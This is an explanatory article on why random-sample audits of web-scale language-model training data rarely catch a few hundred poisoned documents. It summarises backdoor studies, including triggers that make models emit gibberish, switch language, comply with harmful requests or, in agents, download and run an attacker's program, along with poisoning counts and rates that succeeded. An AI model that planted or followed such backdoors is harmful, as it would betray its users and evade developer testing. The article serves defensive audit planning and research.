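# Auditing web-scale training data for rare poisoned examples: what random samples can and cannot find

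## What is a poisoned training example, and what does a sampling audit do?

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text across a large collection of documents, its training corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning is the deliberate planting or altering of training documents to change how the finished model behaves, and each such document is called a poisoned document, or a poison. Corpus builders and outside researchers often check their data with a sampling audit, in which they draw some documents at random and read them. This works well for finding faults that affect a large share of the corpus. Poisoning is harder to find this way because it can take few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned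 documents were enough at every corpus size they tried.

### How a web corpus is made

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies web pages and publishes the archives for free. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the crawl of 7 to 20 August 2026 captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, and 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. The October crawl captured 2.16 billion pages. Raw captures include menus, scripts and page code, so the next step is text extraction, which keeps only the words. In the August archive, the compressed page captures take up 84.78 tebibytes and the plain-text versions take up 5.84 tebibytes.

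Filtering comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it in unusual detail for the Olmo 3 models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its training data. The team started from 104 Common Crawl archives up to the end of 2024. Rule-based filters removed blocklisted addresses, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, common spam phrases and text that was not in English. Deduplication, the removal of exact or near copies, removed three quarters of what remained. The team then sorted the remaining web pages by 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, added scientific papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedia text, and decided how much of each to use.

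| Stage (Ettinger and colleagues) | Documents |
|---|---|
| Web pages extracted from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Pool, with the other sources added | 9.97 billion |
| Final pretraining mix | 3.87 billion |

None of these filters targets planted text, though they presumably remove some poisons by accident, as they might any odd-looking page. The choice of stage also matters for an audit, since the model learns only from the final mix. N, the number of documents in the corpus, is 3.87 billion for Olmo 3 if one counts the documents the model trained on, and 65 times that if one counts everything the crawler collected. The smaller figure may include repeats, since a mix can contain the same document more than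 once. Olmo 3's code portion grew from 167 million documents in the pool to 526 million in the mix.

Other current corpora are of similar size or larger. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection in almost 200 languages, with about 18 billion documents in English and 11 billion in other languages. The main web corpus in *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another openly documented model, holds about 6.4 billion documents averaging 544 words, or about 3.5 trillion words. Reading that corpus at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take about 117,000 years.

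Reading every document is impractical even for smaller collections. The Slovak portion of FineWeb2, a web corpus that covers more than a thousand languages, has 26.5 million documents, which would take the same reader almost 390 years. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, calculated that having a language model classify a short extract from each document once would cost between roughly $12,000 and $90,000, depending on how overhead is counted.

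Nobody reads these corpora, and for a long time that seemed acceptable. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note that dataset builders accepted quantity over quality partly because large models tolerate a great deal of random error. Random errors mostly cancel because they push a model in different directions, but poisoned examples all push it the same way, so a tiny amount of poison can have an effect that the same amount of random error would not. When they wrote the paper, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set.

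### Pretraining data and post-training data

The data described so far are pretraining data, the bulk text from which a model acquires language and general knowledge. Developers then put the model through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Post-training uses far fewer examples, in different formats: questions with good answers, pairs of better and worse responses, and problems with checkable solutions. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.27 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. That is roughly one fine-tuning example for every 1,700 pretraining documents. They also used 200,000 prompts for preference training and 104,869 for reinforcement learning. The stages overlap somewhat, because Olmo 3 also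 had a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens (word fragments, the units models process) that mixed in some instruction data.

Reading 1,000 random examples covers about 0.04% of the fine-tuning set but only about 0.00003% of the pretraining mix. Post-training data also come from different sources. Ettinger and colleagues assembled theirs largely from public collections and from answers that other models generated. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though they say the practicality of this route is less well studied than that of poisoning through the web.

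### Backdoors and triggers

Souly and colleagues trained models to continue English text in English unless it contained a particular phrase, in which case the models switched to German. The switch was a harmless stand-in for something worse. The phrase is the trigger, the learned habit of switching languages when it appears is the backdoor, and the training documents that taught the habit are the poisoned documents. If K of the N documents in the corpus are poisoned, the poisoning rate is K/N.

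A poisoned example doesn't have to create a backdoor. Planted text could instead shift a model's answers on some subject all the time, without a trigger, and ordinary testing might detect that. Backdoors are harder to detect because developers test a model by scoring its responses to a large set of prompts for qualities such as accuracy and safety. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, a backdoored model gives the same responses as a sound one and gets the same scores, however many prompts the developer uses.

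In the German experiment, Souly and colleagues measured how often the trigger worked, and also how often the model stayed in English when the text contained no trigger or a different phrase that resembled it. In the poisoned models whose results they plotted, neither of the last two rates got worse, so a tester who came close to the right phrase would still have seen a model behaving normally. The researchers could measure the backdoor only because they had chosen the phrase. In their largest experiments, which used another backdoor, they appended the trigger to 300 test prompts and compared the output with what the model wrote without it. An outside auditor cannot make that comparison without first guessing the trigger.

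This is why auditors turn to the data. The documents that caused the behaviour are still in the corpus, and someone who reads one may well see the trigger, but these documents are hard to find.

### What auditors do with a random sample

In a sampling audit, the auditor draws a fixed number of documents, n, so that every document in the corpus has the same chance of selection. Readers check these documents against a written list of faults and count the faulty ones. Because the draw is random, the share of faulty documents in the sample estimates the share in the whole corpus. As long as the sample is a small part of the corpus, the estimate's precision depends on n and hardly at all on the corpus size, N. This makes the method attractive for very large collections.

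The best-known example is *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), which audited five large multilingual datasets to find out whether their text was usable, particularly in languages with few speakers online. Fifty-one volunteers, who together covered about 70 languages, rated 100 random lines from each of 205 language-specific corpora, with one person rating each line. A line could be anything from a single word to a short paragraph. Raters labelled each line as correct text, text in the wrong language, or not language at all, with a further label for wrong translations in datasets of translated pairs. They also marked correct lines that were only fragments or boilerplate, and flagged offensive or pornographic content. An English speaker could rate 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, but a sample in an unfamiliar language could take up to two hours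 of research with dictionaries.

Averaged over languages, the share of correct lines ranged from 24% in the worst of the five datasets to 87% in the best, and 15 of the 205 samples contained no correct sentences. A small sample is enough to show that a corpus is mostly junk. The volunteers read about 21,000 sentences out of some 18 billion, and in the two largest datasets they read only 0.00004% and 0.00006% of the sentences. Kreutzer and colleagues call their error figures rough estimates, and they did not pick the languages at random, since they favoured the smallest corpora. The estimates for rare labels are much less reliable than those for common ones. For mC4, one of the two largest datasets, the average share of offensive lines was 0.06%, or about three of the lines read.

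Later audits kept the design and varied the details. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports a check of 22 languages in which readers compared 50 random documents from each of four groups of crawls, separated by source and age. Each group is a stratum, a part of the corpus that the auditor samples separately. Unnatural-sounding text was about half as common in the newer Common Crawl group as in the other three, a difference that one pooled sample would have hidden.

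For the successor corpus, Oepen and colleagues had speakers of 23 languages inspect between 50 and 1,000 documents each, 348 on average, and reported each result as a range that accounts for sampling error. The range for pornographic pages in English was 0 to 2%. That is reassuring for someone deciding whether to train on the corpus, but 2% of 18 billion pages would be 360 million. The results also depend on the annotator. Of two people who annotated Czech, one marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and the other 1%.

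The Slovak audit shows a case where sampling works well. Šuppa and colleagues found a network of machine-generated pages that made up 5.32% of the corpus, or 1.4 million documents, all of which had passed the automatic filters. They used a software agent that could query the corpus and choose what to read, but a language model given the openings of 300 randomly drawn documents proposed the same group. At 5.32%, about sixteen of those 300 should come from the network. If the same corpus held 250 poisoned documents, they would be one in every 106,000.

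### Four things an audit might be for

An audit can serve at least four separate purposes, and a sample large enough for one can be useless for another.

The hand audits above all estimated how common a fault is, as a proportion such as K/N. A sample of a few hundred documents usually gives that proportion to within several percentage points, which is enough to judge general quality. But the proportion is the wrong quantity to estimate when looking for poison. If 250 of the 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 mix were poisoned, the rate would be 0.0000065%. An auditor who reported 0% would be off by less than 0.00001 percentage points, and the model might still have a backdoor.

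An auditor can raise an alarm without knowing K. Finding and recognising one poison is enough, because it supplies clues, such as a phrase, a website or a date, that help find the others. The relevant measure is the detection probability, the chance that the audit flags at least one poison. It depends on how many poisons the n sampled documents are likely to contain and how likely the reader is to recognise them.

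If the aim is instead to remove the poison, the auditor must catch all K documents, or enough of them that the rest are too few to affect the model. Sampling cannot do this, because it leaves every unread document in the corpus. Reading 10,000 documents without error would still leave the other 3.87 billion unchecked. Removal requires a procedure that covers the entire corpus, and the measure of that procedure is recall, the share of all poisoned documents it catches.

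The most demanding aim is to prove that no poisoned documents remain (K = 0), even among those nobody read. A sample of 1,000 documents would be expected to turn up nothing suspicious whether the corpus is clean or has 250 poisoned documents among billions, so a clean sample can hardly distinguish the two. It can support an upper bound, showing that poisoned documents probably make up less than some stated share of the corpus. Reading all N documents would remove the uncertainty from sampling, but the proof would then depend entirely on whether the readers can recognize a poisoned document.

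## How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Before 2025, researchers usually measured a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first test of whether poisoned pretraining data can compromise a finished chatbot. They assumed an attacker could poison 0.1% of the corpus's tokens, which would be a billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion.

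The researchers trained models of roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on 100 billion tokens each, then gave them ordinary post-training on clean data. Three of the four attacks used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private instructions in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and planted a false belief or a preference for some product. After post-training, every attack except the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack was the most durable and persisted when 0.001% of the training data was poisoned.

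If a backdoor needs a fixed percentage of the training data, large models are fairly safe, because an attacker needs ten times as much poison for a corpus ten times bigger. The poison would also be easy to find. At 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 documents would contain about one poisoned document, assuming the poisons are of average length. But Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents mattered, because they trained all their models on the same amount of text, so each percentage corresponded to one number of documents.

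### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their proportion by holding the number fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. The corpora ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and corpus size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and used three random seeds for each of the resulting 24 configurations, for a total of 72 models.

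The researchers used the gibberish backdoor from the earlier study. They measured its effect by perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, and counted the text as visibly damaged if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase had passed 200 by the end of training at every model size.

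The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Although the poisoning rate differed more than twentyfold, the outcome was almost the same. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across model sizes, after each model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents. Since the team tried only three counts, the experiment shows only that the threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250 documents.

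In the German-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an openly released model with 6.9 billion parameters, and tested a wider range of poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 5% of documents. Runs that had trained on the same number of poisoned documents had similar success rates whatever the share, except when many poisons fell in the same batch, the group of documents that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. The backdoor then needed more poisons to reach the same success rate. When batches consisted entirely of poisons, the backdoor took hold after about four of them, or roughly 4,000 documents. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the backdoor, so poisons that arrive together are partly wasted. In a real web corpus, a few hundred poisons would rarely share a batch.

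### Fine-tuning data

The pattern also held in post-training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisons still determined whether the backdoor worked. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they taught it to switch to German. At all three dataset sizes, 50 to 90 poisons were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time. Ninety poisons are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

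The amount of clean data did matter slightly. In equations fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisons needed grew with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so a hundredfold increase in data raises the requirement by about three poisons for Llama and five for GPT-3.5. Souly and colleagues warn that many other equations would fit equally well, so the exact form means little. The learning rate, which sets how far the model moves at each adjustment, had a much larger effect. For GPT-3.5, lowering it from the highest setting to the lowest raised the number of poisons needed from 20 to 90. The requirement is therefore near-constant as the corpus grows under a given training recipe, which doesn't imply that the same number of documents is enough under every recipe.

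### Backdoors in agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that is harder to teach and more dangerous than one that produces gibberish or German. They poisoned the pretraining data of agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer, so that the trigger would make the agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on the same 100 billion tokens, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens. Post-training used only clean data and ended with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

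The backdoor survived post-training, but its strength varied widely. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the malicious command. The largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. The success rates for single attempts were 50.9% and 1.8%. These results are for the more effective of two styles of poisoned document. With the other style, the same share of poison gave 3.2% and 0.0%, so the documents' content can matter far more than their number.

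Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the attack success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The middle figure is an average over three runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, but average success rose with model size for both triggers. Unpoisoned models never issued the command, and poisoned ones issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

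These poisons averaged about 200 tokens, so 0.1% of the corpus was about half a million documents, far more than a few hundred. To test smaller amounts, Hu and colleagues retrained the largest model with the rare-string trigger at lower rates, one run each. The success rate fell to 0.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or 50,000 documents. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, or about 14 of 1,000 prompts, with 32 attempts at each. They attributed the increase to noise because less poison should not work better. This last model scored 0% on the same tasks without the trigger, but some of the more heavily poisoned models reached 1.0% on trigger-free prompts by the same measure. The result suggests that a trace of the backdoor remained, but a single run can't establish much more.

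With 250 documents, the attack's success rate after post-training was 0.0% in five single runs, which together covered all three model sizes and both triggers. The experiments differ from those of Souly and colleagues in several ways, so the results don't contradict each other. Here the agent's behaviour was more complicated, the test came after post-training rather than straight after pretraining, and the 250 short documents held about 50,000 tokens of poison instead of 420,000. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple backdoor and may be much too low for others.

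### Why the number might stay the same

The simplest explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. A language model learns what usually follows a phrase from the documents that contain it. When the phrase is rare, nearly all of those documents are poisoned, and adding a billion clean documents without the phrase doesn't change that. A common phrase also appears in many clean documents, which show the model what normally comes next. A bigger corpus has more of these, so the attacker would need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues used an invented marker and a nonsense phrase in Latin as triggers, so their results don't show how many poisoned documents a common phrase would need.

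Souly and colleagues offer a different reason, that larger models learn better from few examples, which could offset the dilution from more clean data. The agent experiments fit this, since larger models learned the backdoor better from identical data. But the two explanations can be tested separately, and the evidence suggests that dilution is weak to begin with. When they kept a model's size fixed and gave it four times as much clean text, from half the standard amount to double, 250 poisoned documents still worked, so there was little dilution for extra learning ability to offset.

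*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a third, mathematical account. It analyses how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it shifts an input from normal, when a fraction π of one class of training examples is poisoned. The model is a single artificial neuron, small enough to solve exactly. In a model that can only weigh fixed features of its input, training gives the trigger a weight proportional to πα, where α is the trigger's strength. At test time that weight is multiplied by α again, so the trigger's effect grows as πα². If the neuron can also learn a new feature that responds to the square of the trigger, the weight grows as πα² and the effect as πα⁴. Cutting the poisoned fraction a hundredfold then requires a trigger about 3.2 times stronger for the same effect, compared with 10 times without feature learning.

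Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with a near-constant count. It only partly explains such a count, because in their model a smaller fraction still requires a stronger trigger, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the same trigger while the fraction fell twentyfold. Seddik and Seddik's supporting experiments used synthetic data and small image collections, with poisoned fractions between 1% and 36%, whereas 0.00016% of the tokens was enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' largest model. The analysis does show that a defender who reasons from simpler models will expect the trigger to be more conspicuous than it needs to be.

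### What an ideal learner could withstand

Language models may be vulnerable to poisoning because of how developers train them, or because no learning method could do better. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a general limit on how much poisoning any method can tolerate. Suppose the best possible learner for a task needs m clean examples to get a particular answer right with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that, given N training examples of which some may be poisoned, no method can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/m poisons and still get that answer right. It does not specify the constant. It assumes a strong attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them. Such an attacker can reduce the learner's accuracy to that of a random guess by altering around one example in m.

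The conjecture is based on the idea that a learner needs at least m examples to understand the task. If N/m of the N training examples are poisoned, a random sample of m examples will contain one poison on average, so the learner can't count on a clean set of the size it needs. If m = 1,000, a training set of one million examples could tolerate roughly 1,000 poisons, and a set of ten million could tolerate roughly 10,000.

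The conjecture implies that, for a fixed task, the number of poisons the best defence can tolerate grows in proportion to the corpus, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number needed for a backdoor barely grew at all. The two are compatible because N/m is a ceiling on what the best defence could withstand, and ordinary training is not designed to reach it. Wang and colleagues point to a defence that would reach it, up to a constant factor, if the conjecture is true. The developer splits the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote, so each planted document corrupts at most one voter. To be sure of outvoting 250 poisons, a developer would need at least 501 models. Each model would get about 7.7 million of the 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 mix. At around 700 tokens per document, that is less than half of what the smallest model of Souly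 and colleagues received at the standard ratio. The models would perform poorly, and each answer would take 501 times as much computation.

For a rare trigger, even the upper limit on the number of poisons needed may be low. One case in which Wang and colleagues prove their conjecture is pure memorisation, where each possible input has its own unrelated answer. With M possible inputs, the learner needs on the order of M examples, and the attacker succeeds by poisoning about N/M of the N training examples, which is about how often any one input appears. If a trigger phrase works like such an input, the attacker needs about as many poisons as there are clean documents containing the phrase. For a phrase that almost nobody writes, that number stays tiny as the corpus grows. This is only an analogy, because language models do more than memorise, and a model could learn from clean text to ignore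 strange phrases in general.

Wang and colleagues have proved the conjecture only for three simplified kinds of task. The conjecture concerns attacks on one chosen answer at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it may overstate how much an attacker can lower a model's overall accuracy, because the poisons that spoil one answer may not spoil another. This objection matters less for backdoors, which have a narrow target.

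### Where the evidence runs out

The largest model in these pretraining experiments has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. The web corpus in the K2-V2 report is more than ten times that size, at about 3.5 trillion words. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off, but their models stop at 4 billion parameters. The near-constant count over a twentyfold range is good evidence for the direction of the trend, but weaker evidence for the exact number at untested scales.

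Further training can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the German backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how the poisons had been mixed into the data. Fine-tuning with poisons only at the start, followed by 100,000 clean examples, brought the success rate close to zero. They also ran a stand-in for safety training, which taught the models to answer German questions in English. It nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5. That training was aimed almost directly at the planted behaviour, though, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does might never train against it. None of these studies shows that a few hundred pretraining poisons survive a realistic post-training process. Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both saw backdoors survive, but nearly every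 successful case used far more poison.

Phantom Transfer, an attack on fine-tuning data, depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. The behaviours triggered so far are also simple: gibberish, a change of language, or a fixed command. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data, but 250 documents failed to produce a working agent backdoor, which suggests that they may.

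An auditor still has to choose a value of K to plan for. A sensible starting point is 250, the smallest count that worked in every pretraining run by Souly and colleagues. Harder backdoors seem to need more poisoned documents, but a sample that could find 250 would also find these larger numbers, if a reader would recognise them equally well. The studies report shares of tokens, but an auditor samples documents, so the table adds a rough conversion. It assumes that an ordinary web document has about 700 tokens, which is close to the K2-V2 average of 544 words. The fine-tuning rows count examples directly.

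| Study and setting | Poisons | Poisoning rate | Roughly one poison in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, four attacks | 100 million tokens | 0.1% of tokens | not known | three survived post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | 1 million tokens | 0.001% of tokens | not known | survived post-training |
| Souly and colleagues, 600M to 13B parameters | 100 | 0.0014% to 0.00006% of tokens | 170,000 to 3.7 million documents | failed |
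| Souly and colleagues, 600M parameters | 250 | 0.0035% of tokens | 69,000 documents | worked |
| Souly and colleagues, 13B parameters | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens | 1.5 million documents | worked |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5, 1,000 examples | 50 to 90 | 5% to 9% of examples | 11 to 20 examples | over 80% success |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5, 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 0.09% of examples | 1,100 to 2,000 examples | over 80% success |
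| Hu and colleagues, 4B agent | about 500,000 | 0.1% of tokens | 290 documents | 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts, by trigger |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B agent, one run | 50,000 | 0.01% of tokens | 2,900 documents | 0.8% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B agent, one run | 2,500 | 0.0005% of tokens | 57,000 documents | 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, 0.6B to 4B agents, five runs | 250 | 0.0003% to 0.00005% of tokens | 86,000 to 570,000 documents | 0.0% of prompts |

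## How large must a random sample be?

An auditor who suspects that a corpus contains 250 poisoned documents needs to know how many documents to read to have a good chance of finding at least one. That chance depends only on N, K and n if every document is equally likely to be selected and the reader recognises every poisoned one. Real readers miss some, and a reader who overlooks half of them would need a sample twice as large. The sample sizes that follow assume a perfect reader, so they are minimums.

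### The chance of drawing at least one poison

The easiest way to find the chance that a random sample contains at least one poisoned document is to work out the chance that it contains none and subtract that from 1. Suppose a corpus has ten documents, two of them poisoned, and the auditor reads three. The first is clean with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are clean, so the second is clean with probability 7/9. If both are clean, the third is clean with probability 6/8. Multiplying the three fractions gives 0.47, so the auditor has a 53% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document.

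The same reasoning works for a corpus of any size, with n fractions to multiply. Counting gives a shorter way to write the result. If C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b documents from a, there are C(N, n) possible samples, all equally likely, and C(N − K, n) of them contain no poison. The detection probability is therefore exactly

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n).

For the ten documents this is 1 − 56/120, the same 53%. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula.

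It is awkward to use when N runs to hundreds of millions, but it simplifies well. If the sample is a small part of the corpus, taking documents out hardly changes the proportion of poisons among those left. Each fraction in the product is then close to 1 − K/N, and the chance of missing every poison is close to (1 − K/N)^n. When K/N is small, 1 − K/N is itself very close to exp(−K/N), where exp is the exponential function. The detection probability is then approximately

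1 − exp(−nK/N).

A random sample of n documents contains nK/N poisoned documents on average. When that average is one, the chance that a sample contains any is only 63%, because some samples hold two or more and others hold none. The chance rises to 86% with an average of two and 95% with an average of three.

### The rule of three

Auditors often aim for a 95% chance of detection, which leaves a 5% chance of missing every poison. Setting exp(−nK/N) to 0.05 means that nK/N must equal the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Rounding up to 3 gives the rule of three:

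n ≈ 3N/K.

In words, the auditor should read enough documents to expect three poisons among them. For a 99% chance the 3 becomes 4.6.

Inspectors in other fields have used this arithmetic for decades. By 1940, factories could use published tables for sampling batches of goods. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities*, from the American food inspection service (FSIS), gives the sample sizes needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. It lists 300 samples for a violation rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, the lowest rate in the table. A corpus with 250 poisoned documents among 260 million has a rate about a thousand times lower than 0.1%.

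Accountants call the method discovery sampling. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, they use it when they expect a fault to be rare and want to know whether it occurs at all. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide for US government auditors, tabulates the chance of finding at least one error in a population of 500. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a guide from an American national laboratory, applies the hypergeometric formula to contaminated buildings. The inspector divides the surfaces into equal squares and tests some of them at random. PNNL's guide assumes that the inspector knows N, draws at random and never misclassifies a sample, and these assumptions apply directly to a corpus.

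### Lessons from election audits

Election fraud is closer to data poisoning than a spill or a clerical error is, because the person responsible wants to stay hidden. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, asked how many voting precincts officials should recount by hand to catch tampering with the electronic totals. He assumed that an adversary would corrupt only as many precincts as the fraud required, since each extra one raises the risk of discovery.

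His running example has 400 precincts, ten of them corrupt. The rule of three gives a sample of 120, but the exact formula gives 103. The rule overshoots here because it ignores the fact that an auditor never draws the same precinct twice, which matters when the sample is a large part of the whole. Rivest's correction, N(1 − exp(−3/K)), gives just under 104. A later paper by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, recommended a slightly different formula for 95% confidence:

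n = (N − (K − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/K)).

They proved that this sample is always large enough and at most three items larger than necessary. For 250 poisoned documents in a large corpus, it is 1.19% of the documents. The rule of three gives 1.2%, which is close enough for planning.

Election auditors can also choose K based on the winner's margin and the number of votes an adversary would risk altering in each precinct. Suppose the margin is 1% of the votes and the adversary would not risk altering more than 20% of the votes in any precinct. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two, so each corrupt precinct can shift the gap by 40% of its votes. The adversary then needs to corrupt 2.5% of the precincts, or ten out of 400.

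Unlike an election, training data has no published margin of victory. The nearest substitute is an experimental result such as the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, though other backdoors may need more. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool-call backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model, no fine-tuning run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, which the study defined as the attack working at least 90% of the time. A run that counted as a failure could still leave a model that misbehaved often, since in one setting four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

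Halving K doubles the required sample. An auditor looking for the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues at its full strength, roughly one poisoned document in 290, would need to read about 870 documents. At their lowest poisoning rate, with 2,500 documents and only a faint trace of the backdoor, the auditor would need to read about 170,000.

### A fixed rate and a fixed count

If attackers always poisoned the same percentage of a corpus, the sample an auditor needs would not depend on the size of the corpus. Rivest compares this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand. If a certain fraction of the grains is black, a handful is enough to find one, whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach. But if somebody mixes in exactly 250 black grains, however much sand there is, a handful from the cup may well contain one, while a handful from the beach almost certainly won't.

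The chance that a random sample of n documents misses all K poisons in a corpus of N can be approximated in two ways. Each of the n draws has to miss the poisons, which gives about (1 − K/N)^n, and each of the K poisons has to fall outside the sample, which gives about (1 − n/N)^K. Aslam and colleagues point out that the exact formula gives the same value when K and n are swapped, so both approaches are correct. If K/N is fixed, the first formula depends only on n, so the auditor needs a fixed number of documents. If K is fixed, the second depends only on n/N, so the auditor needs a fixed share of the corpus. For 250 poisons that share is about 1.2%, and the number of documents to read grows in proportion to the corpus.

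The table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document, assuming a reader who makes no mistakes and spends one minute on each document. The first three rows apply to any corpus much larger than the sample.

| Poisons | Documents in corpus | One poison in | Documents to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | any large number | 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
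| 0.1% | any large number | 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | any large number | 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 250 | 100,000 | 400 | 1,190 | 20 hours |
| 250 | 12 million | 48,000 | 143,000 | 2,400 hours |
| 250 | 260 million | 1.04 million | 3.1 million | 52,000 hours |
| 250 | 3.87 billion | 15.5 million | 46 million | 770,000 hours |

If a document averages 1,000 tokens, the rows for 12 million and 260 million documents correspond to the standard corpora of the smallest and largest models that Souly and colleagues trained. At 700 tokens, closer to the average in K2-V2, the larger corpus would hold 371 million documents and the required sample would rise to 4.4 million. The last row is the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. A minute per document is also optimistic, since a 544-word page takes more than two minutes to read at an ordinary speed.

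A sample of 1,000 documents, which is more than most hand audits read in any one language, has about a 0.1% chance of containing at least one of 250 poisons among 260 million documents. For that sample to have a 95% chance, the corpus would need about 780,000 poisons. Accepting a lower chance of detection doesn't help much, because even a 50% chance of finding one of the 250 requires 720,000 documents. A 99% chance requires 4.7 million.

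Random sampling can still find very rare poisons, but it becomes expensive at roughly one poison in 10,000 documents, and the cost then rises in proportion to the rarity. At that rate, a 95% chance of finding a poison requires reading 30,000 documents, which is three months' work for one person, or about $15,000 at an assumed $30 an hour. The volunteers in the multilingual audit by Kreutzer and colleagues rated about 21,000 lines, and a sample of 21,000 documents would have an 88% chance of containing a poison at that rate. Reading the 3.1 million documents would take 26 full-time readers a year and cost about $1.6 million, which a large laboratory could afford. The same audit of the Olmo 3 mix would cost about $23 million and give a 95% chance of finding a poison in that one corpus, assuming the readers never make a mistake.

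Whether a fixed-percentage sample is large enough depends on the number of corrupt items rather than their rate. When Rivest was writing, California required officials to recount 1% of precincts, and he argued that such rules have no general statistical justification. By the rule of three, a 1% sample is large enough only if at least 300 precincts are corrupt, but ten might be enough to change the result of a close election in a small county. This objection is weaker for training data if the number of poisoned documents stays near 250 whatever the size of the corpus. Reading 1% of any large corpus would then give a 92% chance of finding at least one, but 1% of a web corpus is millions of documents.

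### Drawing documents instead of files

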